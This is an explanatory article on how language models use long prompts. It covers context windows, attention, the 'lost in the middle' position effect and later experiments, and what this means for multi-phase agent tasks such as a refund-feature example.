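# How language models miss facts in long prompts, and what this does to multi-phase tasks

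## What a context window is and how a multi-phase task fills it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its prompt may contain instructions, documents, earlier messages or computer code. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, appends it and repeats. A few years ago a prompt could be only a few pages long, and now it can be as long as several novels, but models do not use every part of such a prompt equally well. A model may answer correctly from a fact in one place but miss the same fact when it appears elsewhere or when more text surrounds it. This is especially harmful in tasks with several phases, because whether the finished work is right may depend on a requirement that appeared early, among the background documents.

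### Tokens and window sizes

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a long word, or a whole word. Google says a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. Each model family splits text in its own way, so token counts for the same document differ somewhat between developers.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It covers the prompt and also what the model generates, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. In late 2026 the leading developers all offer about a million tokens:

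- Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with at most 128,000 tokens of output.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.
- Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, a single allowance that input and output share.

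By Google's conversion rate, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's research assistant NotebookLM, recalled that the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window in the summer of 2022 (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on a weblog). Most of the growth came soon after that. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) recounts that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens in early 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had 128,000 and Claude 2.1 had 200,000. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later advertised 10 million but was never widely adopted. Google's windows were for a time larger than they are now. In the same remark, from November 2024, Johnson put the capacity at up to 1.5 million words, about twice what a million tokens hold. Google's present limit of 1,048,576 tokens matches the input limit that Willison noted for Gemini 1.5 Pro in March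 2024.

Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for programmers, recommends putting all the tokens into the window by default, rather than starting with older habits such as filtering out text to save tokens. But the window size is only the amount of text the model can accept, and it doesn't determine how much of that text the model uses.

### How a model draws on earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017; Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for one, cites that work for its architecture. A transformer connects tokens through an operation called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query roughly describes what kind of information would help at this point in the text, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself.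 With Q, K and V as the tables of all queries, keys and values, and d as the number of entries in one key, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For a single token, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiply the token's query with the key of each available token, entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum is a score, and it is high when query and key match.
2. Divide each score by √d, which stops scores from growing merely because the lists are long.
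3. Apply softmax: raise the number e to each score and divide by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add them up.

The network repeats this in many parallel units, called heads, and in many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

The attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less for the others. Suppose that one relevant token has a scaled score of 7 and every other token scores 0. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 52 percent of the weight. Among 200,000, it gets about half of one percent, and its score would have to rise to about 12.3 to get 52 percent again. In real networks, training can produce much larger differences between scores, and different heads respond to different things, so this calculation doesn't predict any model's accuracy. But it shows that the scores must separate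 relevant from irrelevant text more sharply in a long prompt than in a short one.

Causal masking restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it by giving every later token a weight of zero. The network therefore computes the keys and values for a paragraph on page 10 without any influence from page 11 or from a question at the end of the prompt. Position encoding adds information about the order of the text, which the scores would not otherwise reflect. Without it, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would produce the same set of keys. The 2017 design adds a pattern of numbers for each position to the token's own numbers. Many later models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that a score depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are.

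### Missing text and unused text

A model can get a fact wrong even when someone put it in the prompt. Software may have cut the fact before it reached the model because the text was too long, or the model may have received the fact and not used it.

Willison ran into the cutting problem in January 2025 while trying a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that accepts a million tokens. His prompt held all the Python code of a software project, about 63,000 tokens, and asked for a detailed description. The answer covered only what appeared to be the last file. The usage report showed that the model had received only 2,048 tokens. Ollama, the program that ran the model on Willison's computer, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had dropped the rest of the prompt without a warning.

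Commercial services can be stricter and refuse the whole prompt, which is probably better for the user because a partial reading can't be mistaken for a full one. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, quotes the error returned when the service refused a prompt of more than 131,072 tokens, although the model's documentation gave the limit as 1,048,576.

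A model can fail to use a fact even when the fact is in its context window. In December 2023, Willison reported on Anthropic's test of Claude 2.1, which had a 200,000-token window. The questions depended on a single sentence deep inside a long text, and the model scored 27 percent. Anthropic then added one line at the end of the prompt, which began the model's answer for it by introducing the most relevant sentence. The score rose to 98 percent. The added line contained none of the facts in question, so the model must already have had access to them.

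It can be hard for a user to tell whether the model missed text in its context window or the app removed that text before the model received it. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, collected complaints that chats in the Gemini app lose early instructions well before reaching the advertised million tokens. One user estimated the real limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Others replied that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, provided the full window, which would suggest that the app was trimming the conversation. Google had not responded when the article appeared, and without a token count for each call, the complaints are consistent with either explanation.

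### Why the prompt keeps growing

Using a model does not ordinarily change its parameters, the numbers learned during training. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless software puts it into the next prompt. In a chat, the model can respond to earlier messages because the program around it sends them again. Some services store the conversation on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the stored text still takes up room in the context window.

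The same holds for an agent, a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file reader or a test program, receives the result and chooses its next step. The record of its reasoning, tool calls and results is its trajectory. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the whole trajectory again at every step. If the trajectory grows to 200,000 tokens in 100 equal steps, the model receives 10.1 million tokens of input in total.

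At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens, that run would cost $101 before any charge for output. Developers reduce the cost with caching, which stores the network's work on the opening of a prompt for reuse. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to write to the cache and $1 to read from it, which lowers the cost of the run to about $12. Google Cloud applies caching automatically when prompts share an opening of at least 4,096 tokens. Caching doesn't shorten the history, so each new token still competes for the model's attention with everything before it.

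### A task in four phases

Suppose an agent has to add refunds to an online shop's software. It first reads the existing code and documents, then plans, writes and tests the new code, and finally reviews the result. A rule in the middle of a design document, at token 30,000, requires a second employee to approve any refund above 500 euros.

| Phase | Tokens added | Prompt length at the end | Distance from the rule to the end | What depends on the rule |
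| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Reading | 80,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | Nothing yet |
| Planning | 5,000 | 85,000 | 55,000 | Whether the plan has an approval step and a place to record who approved |
| Implementation | 90,000 | 175,000 | 145,000 | Whether the code checks for approval before it sends money |
| Review | 25,000 | 200,000 | 170,000 | Whether the agent tries a large refund without approval |

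The rule stays at token 30,000, and because of causal masking its keys and values stay as they were when the agent first read it. The prompt keeps growing after it, so the rule is 37.5 percent of the way into the prompt at the end of the reading phase and 15 percent at the end of the review. Neither position is close to the start or end of the prompt. If accuracy follows the U-shaped curve, high for facts at the start and end and low for those between, the agent is more likely to miss the rule than a fact near either end.

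The task fills a fifth of a million-token window, so nothing gets cut and the only risk is that the model fails to use text it still has. A 128,000-token window would fill up 43,000 tokens into the implementation. If the software around the model then dropped the oldest text first, the rule would disappear 30,000 tokens later, with 17,000 tokens of implementation and the entire review still to come. The agent might well plan for approvals correctly and then review its code without access to the rule.

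The decisions also depend on one another, and much depends on the plan, even though planning is the shortest of the four phases at 5,000 tokens. If the plan leaves out approvals, the agent starts coding with a faulty plan immediately before the code and the rule 55,000 tokens back. A review that compares the code with the plan will find that they agree. If the plan restates the rule, a second copy sits between tokens 80,000 and 85,000, at most 5,000 tokens before the coding begins and at most 120,000 tokens from the end of the review.

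### "Context rot" and its suspected causes

By mid-2025, people who worked with such tools were calling the problem "context rot". Willison (2025), in a June 18 post, credits the phrase to a Hacker News commenter called Workaccount2. The commenter wrote that output quality drops quickly as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", and that with Gemini 2.5 quality starts to slip around 100,000 tokens even when the context is good. The commenter's remedy was to ask for a summary and start again with a fresh instance. This is a manual form of what developers now call compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a model-written summary.

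The complaint was older than the phrase. In a January 2025 comment that Willison also preserved, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Both figures are users' impressions of models that their developers have since replaced, so neither shows where trouble starts today. People still use the phrase for any loss of reliability as a prompt grows, whatever the reason.

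Breunig describes four problems that can arise in a context: an error that the model keeps returning to, a history so long that the model neglects what it learned in training, unnecessary facts that influence the answer, and pieces of information that contradict each other. The list doesn't include a fact's position in the prompt, which researchers have studied at length in experiments.

The agent in the refund task might overlook the approval rule during review for four reasons. The first is the rule's position, since a model may be less likely to use a fact that is far from both ends of the prompt. The second is length, since a prompt of 200,000 tokens may lower accuracy wherever the rule is and whatever else the prompt contains. The third is distractors, which are irrelevant text, especially text that resembles the answer. For instance, the model may use an older document with a different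 approval limit instead of the rule. The fourth is accumulated errors, since a wrong step in the plan may have stayed in the history and every later step may have built on it.

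## Moving the answer among twenty documents

Position is the easiest of the four suspected causes to isolate. An experimenter keeps the question and the documents the same, moves only the document that holds the answer, and counts how often the model answers correctly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on the models of the time in *Lost in the Middle* and found the U-shaped curve, which is still usually called by the paper's title. Other groups have since repeated the test with newer models, and the results depend heavily on the task and the kind of text around the answer.

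### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They filled the rest of the prompt with distractors, which were the Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked most relevant to the question, leaving out any that contained the answer. No passage had more than 100 tokens, so the prompts were short by current standards. They had about 1,500 tokens for 10 documents, 2,950 for 20 and 4,400 for 30.

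They tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-1.3, and two that anyone could download, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents for each position of the answer document. For comparison, the outer columns show the percentages when the model received no documents and had to answer from what it learned in training, and when it received only the answer document.

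| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer document only |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

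GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first document to the tenth. With the answer in the tenth or fifteenth document, the model did worse than it did with no documents at all. The test with 30 documents needed the version with a 16,000-token window, and that version did worse than it did without documents at all five inner positions tested. Its lowest score there was 50.5 percent, compared with 56.0 percent without documents.

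The U shape is weaker in the other curves. Accuracy varied by less than five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B hardly recovered when the answer was at the end. The last column shows that even with the answer in its best position, the 19 other documents lowered accuracy by 16 points for Claude-1.3 and almost 26 for MPT-30B-Instruct, far more than changing the answer's position did. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat-13B, position had the larger effect.

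Liu and colleagues ran several checks on whether the U-shaped curve was an artefact. The distractors were in order of relevance, like search results, and a model might have learned to favour the top of such a list. When they shuffled the distractors and told the model they had done so, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve was still U-shaped. (*Mixing Matters* (2026), which uses the same kind of data, reports that reordering the distractors changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points on a set of 200 questions.) Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages made the task easier for every model, but accuracy still dropped when the answer was in the middle. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, scored higher than the other models but also had a U-shaped curve.

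The effect of position varied with model size. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, did better only when the answer was near the end of the prompt, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion did better when it was near either end. MPT-30B had the curve even before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training was not the cause. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before the training and about 4 afterwards.

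### Looking up a value by its key

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could find plain matching text, which takes less understanding of language than answering a question from Wikipedia. They gave the models a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, each a key and a value, and asked for the value that belonged to one key. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. The other models had trouble with the longer lists, mostly when the requested pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, a prompt of about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position.

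In these prompts the question came last, so causal masking kept it from influencing how the network processed the data. Liu and colleagues therefore tried putting the question both before and after the data. Every model became nearly perfect on the lookup task, and the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 100 percent with 300 pairs. On the document task, accuracy rose slightly when the answer came first and fell slightly when it came anywhere else. Knowing the question in advance evidently helps a model match an exact string, but it doesn't help much with picking the right passage from 20 on the same subject.

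"Lost in the Middle" also tested two encoder-decoder models, an older design in which one network reads the whole input in both directions and a second writes the answer. Flan-UL2 had trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. On prompts within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the answer. On longer prompts, its accuracy fell when the answer was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL, trained on inputs of 512 tokens, followed a similar pattern. Reading in both directions may help, but it doesn't prevent the drop on prompts longer than those a model trained on. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the curve, and this comparison by itself isn't enough to choose between them, because the encoder-decoder models also differed from the others in size and training.

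### Simple facts in a million tokens

By late 2025, at least one model no longer had the simplest version of the problem. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025), who works at Google, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the script of the sitcom *Friends*, which is longer than the model's window of about a million tokens. McKinnon invented 20 short exchanges, such as one in which Joey has signed up for banjo lessons, and spread them evenly through the script. The model received the script and 26 questions about the invented facts in a single prompt, with its reasoning mode off. McKinnon ran the test at seven lengths, from 13 to 92 percent of the window, and the model answered all 26 questions correctly every time.

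A perfect score can't reveal a small position effect, since a difference between positions only shows up when the model makes mistakes. The test was also easier than the 2023 one because nothing else in the script concerned Joey's banjo lessons, whereas the 2023 test included Wikipedia distractors because they resembled the answer. McKinnon lists this among the limits of the test, along with the lack of reworded questions. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed at an exact lookup in 15,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash managed its lookups in a prompt about 60 times as long. That is progress on simple retrieval, and the 2023 figures don't accurately describe current models.

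The same model doesn't keep its perfect score on harder lookups. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could locate passages in long transcripts. When the wording matched exactly, accuracy stayed above 95 percent up to 400,000 tokens and fell to 84 percent at 900,000. When the match was approximate, it fell to 69 percent. Many of the exact-match errors were off by one place. The test varied length, not position, so it doesn't show whether the errors clustered in the middle.

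Small models can still show a position effect on the original data. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 40 of the 2023 questions. With 20 documents, the model got 52.5 percent right when the answer came first and between 32.5 and 40 percent at the other four positions. That is a gap of only five to eight questions, so the exact numbers mean little. Accuracy did not recover to a comparable level when the answer came last, so the results show a preference for the beginning rather than a U-shaped pattern. When the answer stayed first, accuracy was almost the same with 10 documents (55 percent), 20 (52.5 percent) and 30 (55 percent).

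### Whether a full window changes the curve

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that some studies find the U and others don't because researchers have compared prompts by length in tokens. A prompt of 8,000 tokens fills one model's window but only a sixteenth of another's, so the team measured length as a share of the window, from 6 to 100 percent. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

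Their test items came in pairs. One text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text says outright. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires both statements. The relevant text went at the beginning, middle or end of the irrelevant text. To put a number on the U, they added up how far each end rises above the middle:

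U-strength = (A_first − A_middle) + (A_last − A_middle)

Here A is accuracy at each place, and the strength counts as zero unless both differences are positive. For the 2023 table, with tenth place as the middle, the formula gives 31.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 6.4 for Claude-1.3 and zero for LongChat-13B, whose accuracy was 0.3 points lower with the answer in last place than in the middle.

Averaged over the six models, the U-shaped pattern was strongest in prompts that took up no more than half the window. It peaked at about a quarter of the window for reasoning questions and a little over a third for retrieval questions. In fuller windows, the advantage of placing the relevant text at the beginning faded, and for retrieval it became a disadvantage. Placing the text at the end still helped, so models did better the closer it was to the end. With its window full, Llama-3-70B did best on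 reasoning when the text was last, worse when it was in the middle and worst when it was first.

This explains some of the disagreement, but the 2023 results show that the halfway mark isn't a general rule. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same prompts. Twenty documents filled about 72 percent of the smaller window and 18 percent of the larger one, yet accuracy was almost identical: 75.8, 53.8 and 63.2 percent with the answer in the first, tenth and last places for one version, and 75.7, 54.1 and 63.1 percent for the other. The prompts were so close to Llama 2's limit that 20 of the 2,655 questions didn't fit, but its larger versions still did better when the answer was near the beginning. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no effect on either side of the halfway mark. The share of the window probably matters because of training, since a model may have seen few examples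 near its maximum length. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped curve at shorter lengths could also reflect training on mostly short texts.

Their paired questions also produced a result that is more useful for long tasks. When a model got the retrieval question wrong, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly 35 to 52 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions. When it got the retrieval question right, it answered the reasoning question correctly 72 to 82 percent of the time, and for some models accuracy then hardly depended on position. So the position effect in reasoning seems to come mostly from failing to find the facts rather than failing to combine them. This fits Anthropic's early result with Claude 2.1, which did far better when its answer began by pointing to the most relevant sentence.

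### Moving a whole problem into the middle

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of the task itself, whereas the tests described so far moved a fact and kept the question in place. The researchers placed each school-level mathematics word problem either at the end or in the middle of a long prompt. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles. Prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each condition used 50 problems. The researchers tested five models first and then four newer releases from the same developers.

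The table gives accuracy in percent at about 64,000 tokens. The first number in each cell is for a problem at the end, and the second is for one in the middle. The last four models are the newer releases.

| Model | Filler with worked solutions | Filler of unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
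| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | not tested |

The most striking case is MiMo-v2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Among worked solutions, it solved 96 percent of the problems at the end of the prompt and 8 percent of those in the middle, a drop of 88 points. The drop was 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 24 at 32,000, so it grew much larger with length. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, still lost 32 points at 64,000 tokens. The other three newer models stayed within four points of their scores at the end of the prompt.

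When the filler was unanswered problems, however, every model did worse in the middle, including the new ones, which lost between 18 and 54 points at this length. When the filler was unrelated prose, the effect mostly disappeared. MiMo-v2-Flash, which had lost 88 points when the filler was worked solutions, got every problem right in the middle of 64,000 tokens of ordinary text. Only Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, clearly lost accuracy there, though GLM-4.7-FlashX may have too. So most of these models failed in the middle of a prompt only when the surrounding text resembled the task.

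The wrong answers support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each one matched the correct answer to a problem in the filler. In the first five models, 76 percent of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched, compared with 22 percent at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because most of the answers are small whole numbers, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance. In one extreme case, when Qwen 2.5-7B was given problems in the middle of 8,000 tokens of worked solutions, all of its wrong answers matched the answer to the last problem in the filler. The model had apparently solved that problem instead, or copied its answer.

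For that reason, it's doubtful how far this is a position effect in the sense of the 2023 experiment. It is much easier to tell which word problem to answer when it comes at the end of a prompt than when it is in the middle of a hundred similar problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may explain part of their results, and that their data can't fully separate this from the effect of position. They compared only the middle and the end, so the experiment can't show a U-shaped curve either. With 50 problems per condition, a score near 50 percent is uncertain by about 14 points each way. In the worked-solution tests, only 6 of 27 drops, including the 88-point drop, remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

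A smaller test on multiple-choice science questions, with 8,000-token prompts, gave milder results. All nine models did worse on material in the middle of the prompt, by 6 to 40 points, but only the 40-point drop of Qwen 2.5-7B was statistically significant. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points, while its predecessor lost only 6.

### Repeating the task at the end

Zhang and colleagues also left the problem in the middle and put a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy at the end. Putting two copies in the middle was much less reliable. MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22 to 70 percent, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end still restored both MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 to 96 percent, while Qwen 2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short. The benefit of a copy at the end is unsurprising,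 but it confirms that the models could still solve the problem and that the long filler before it did only limited damage.

Repeating the task also helps in chats. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) measured how well models answer after a long exchange of other questions. After 32,000 tokens of questions from the same field, Gemini Flash kept 74 percent of its normal accuracy when the task appeared only at the start of the conversation, and about 97 percent when the task was repeated.

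Other trials of repetition differed in what they repeated and had mixed results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three standard sets of reading questions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated the entire prompt, so that every token in the second copy could draw on the entire first copy despite causal masking. Across Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off, the doubled prompt won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. With reasoning turned on, the gain was small or absent, perhaps because reasoning models often restate the request on their own.

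For a long task, repeating the instructions at the end of the history takes little effort and seems worth doing, but someone has to know what to repeat. In the refund example, a developer can easily restate "review the refund code", but to restate the approval rule, they would have to know that the agent is about to miss it.

### Instructions in different places

The evidence for a U-shaped curve is much weaker for rules that apply to everything an agent does than for facts that answer one question. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the files programmers use to give standing instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One rule told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. Without the file, the agent wrote that comment in none of 524 functions. McMillan placed the rule at five positions in a 250-line file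 and ran 50 sessions for each position, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

As the rule moved from the top of the file to the bottom, the agent obeyed it in 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0 and 61.8 percent of functions. Compliance did not dip in the middle, and a statistical test found no evidence of a U-shape. The agent did slightly better with the rule at the top, but the difference was within what chance could produce. McMillan warns that the study was too small to exclude a weak U, although it does make effects above about six points unlikely. The agent reads the whole file at the start of a session, so the experiment moved the rule only within the early part of the history and never placed it in the middle of a long one.

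The number of functions the agent had already written in a session mattered more. With each further function, the odds that it would obey the rule fell by 5.6 percent on average. The decline was uneven and differed greatly between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. As a session goes on, the rule gets further from the end of the prompt, but the agent's own functions without the comment also pile up, and the study can't separate these two possible causes.

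In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested short prompts and also found that instructions in the middle did not generally fare worse than the first or last. They gave five open models up to ten checkable instructions at once, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed 88 percent of instructions when given two and 66 percent when given ten. Longer lists contain more middle items, but without a general disadvantage for those items, the U-shaped curve does not explain the decline. Conflicts between instructions explained part of it.

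Unlike studies that found order irrelevant, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later items in a list of constraints better than earlier ones. For Claude and Gemini, though, compliance rose sharply at the 19th constraint and fell sharply at the 20th. Such an abrupt jump might come from the particular constraints in those positions. Even if the advantage for later items is real, it isn't a U-shaped pattern, which would also favor the earliest items.

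### Where the effect still appears

Two more results show how much the shape of the curve depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text. Accuracy was 45.2 percent with the relevant text first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last, although the end would be a sensible place for a document with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

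A position effect is still likely when a model has to pick one document or problem from many similar ones, and the evidence is strongest for small open models. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) treats the U-shaped curve as a problem to train away in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger open models from spring 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, are also less accurate on a task in the middle of the prompt when unanswered questions surround it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no measurable position effect in 2025 when asked directly for a distinctive fact, and there's little reason to expect one in its successors. A large U-shaped effect looks unlikely for standing instructions in the short files and lists that researchers have tested.

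There is least evidence about the models that people now use most. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Developers' own results may not fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four newer models in their study and found no scores from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests.

The position of the approval rule is probably not the main danger for the agent in the refund task. A strong current model would very likely find the rule if someone asked it who must approve a refund of 600 euros. But nobody asks that during the review, and the history may contain other passages about approvals, limits and refunds that look just as relevant.

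## Why the middle of a prompt is used less

Some researchers derive the U-shaped curve from the design of the transformer, which would mean that every transformer has it before training. Others think that models acquire it in training because of what their training tasks reward. If it comes from the training data, better data can probably fix it. Any explanation also has to allow for the newer models in which the position effect is weak or absent.

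### A bias before any training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the curve exists before a model is trained. The argument relies only on causal masking and residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps its own content alongside what attention brings in from other tokens.

In an untrained network the queries and keys are random, so the scores are close to zero and attention is nearly uniform. The first token can attend only to itself, the second gives about half its weight to the first and half to itself, and the hundredth gives about one percent to each of the first hundred tokens, including itself.

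An example with four tokens and two layers of uniform attention shows the effect. After the first layer, token 2 is an equal mixture of tokens 1 and 2, token 3 of tokens 1 to 3, and token 4 of all four. In the second layer, token 4 averages all four results from the first. Token 1 is in every one of them, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521, while token 4 is only in its own, so its share is (1/4) / 4 = 0.063.

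If each token now keeps half of its previous content and takes the other half from attention, then after the first layer token 4 consists of 62.5 percent its own content and 12.5 percent from each of the others. In the second layer, it keeps half of that 62.5 percent and regains 7.8 percentage points through attention, for a total of 39.1 percent.

| Share of each token in the last token's final content | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
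| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual copy | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

The model uses the last token to predict the next one. With attention alone, the last token depends more on text near the start of the prompt. The residual copy adds a second peak in this dependence at the end.

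For long prompts, Chowdhury derives a formula for the influence of a token at position x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and H is the number of layers. With attention alone it is:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Influence is scaled so that the average token has a value of 1. With one layer, every token has an influence of 1. With two layers, influence is 2.3 a tenth of the way into the prompt, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at nine tenths. Residual connections change the curve to a weighted sum of the curves for different numbers of layers. They also add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the final token, where H is the number of layers and α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention.

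To test the formula, Chowdhury gave 2,048 tokens to a randomly initialized model with the 24-layer design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Chowdhury then measured how much a small change to each input token would change the sum of the model's output scores. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the position encoding, which in this model rotates queries and keys, made almost no difference, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction and rotating them changes nothing on average.

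### What the four-token example leaves out

This example doesn't account for what the tokens mean. In the example, every token attends equally to all the tokens before it, whereas a trained model attends to some tokens much more than others. The example also leaves out position encoding and the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

The equal split between attention and residual copy is also an assumption, and the result depends on it. With the same split but 24 layers instead of two, token 1 has 99.7 percent of the influence and token 4, the last token, has about 0.001 percent, so the peak at the end disappears. In a 24-layer network with 2,048 tokens, the formula gives the final token more than an average share only if attention supplies less than about 27 percent of each layer's output.

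A more serious mismatch is at the end of the curve. In the formula, influence falls from the first token to the second-to-last, then spikes at the last one. The lowest point is therefore right before the end (token 3 in the table), not in the middle. In the 2023 experiment with 20 documents, the last document came just before the question, where an untrained network would use it least. GPT-3.5-Turbo still did better with the answer there than in the middle. Chowdhury found that the trained Qwen2 spreads the spike over the last 10 to 15 percent of the prompt, which would cover a final document. But that spreading comes from training, so the untrained curve explains the good results at the start much better than those at the end.

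### Masking against position encoding

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses why transformers favour the start of a prompt. It proves that with causal masking and no residual connections, each added layer shifts influence toward the first token, which in the limit has all the influence. This happens because earlier tokens affect later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and the number of indirect routes grows with each layer.

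Position encoding can pull the other way. One common type lowers the attention score by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues find that the influence of a token x places back is then:

C(t + x, x) · e^(−xm)

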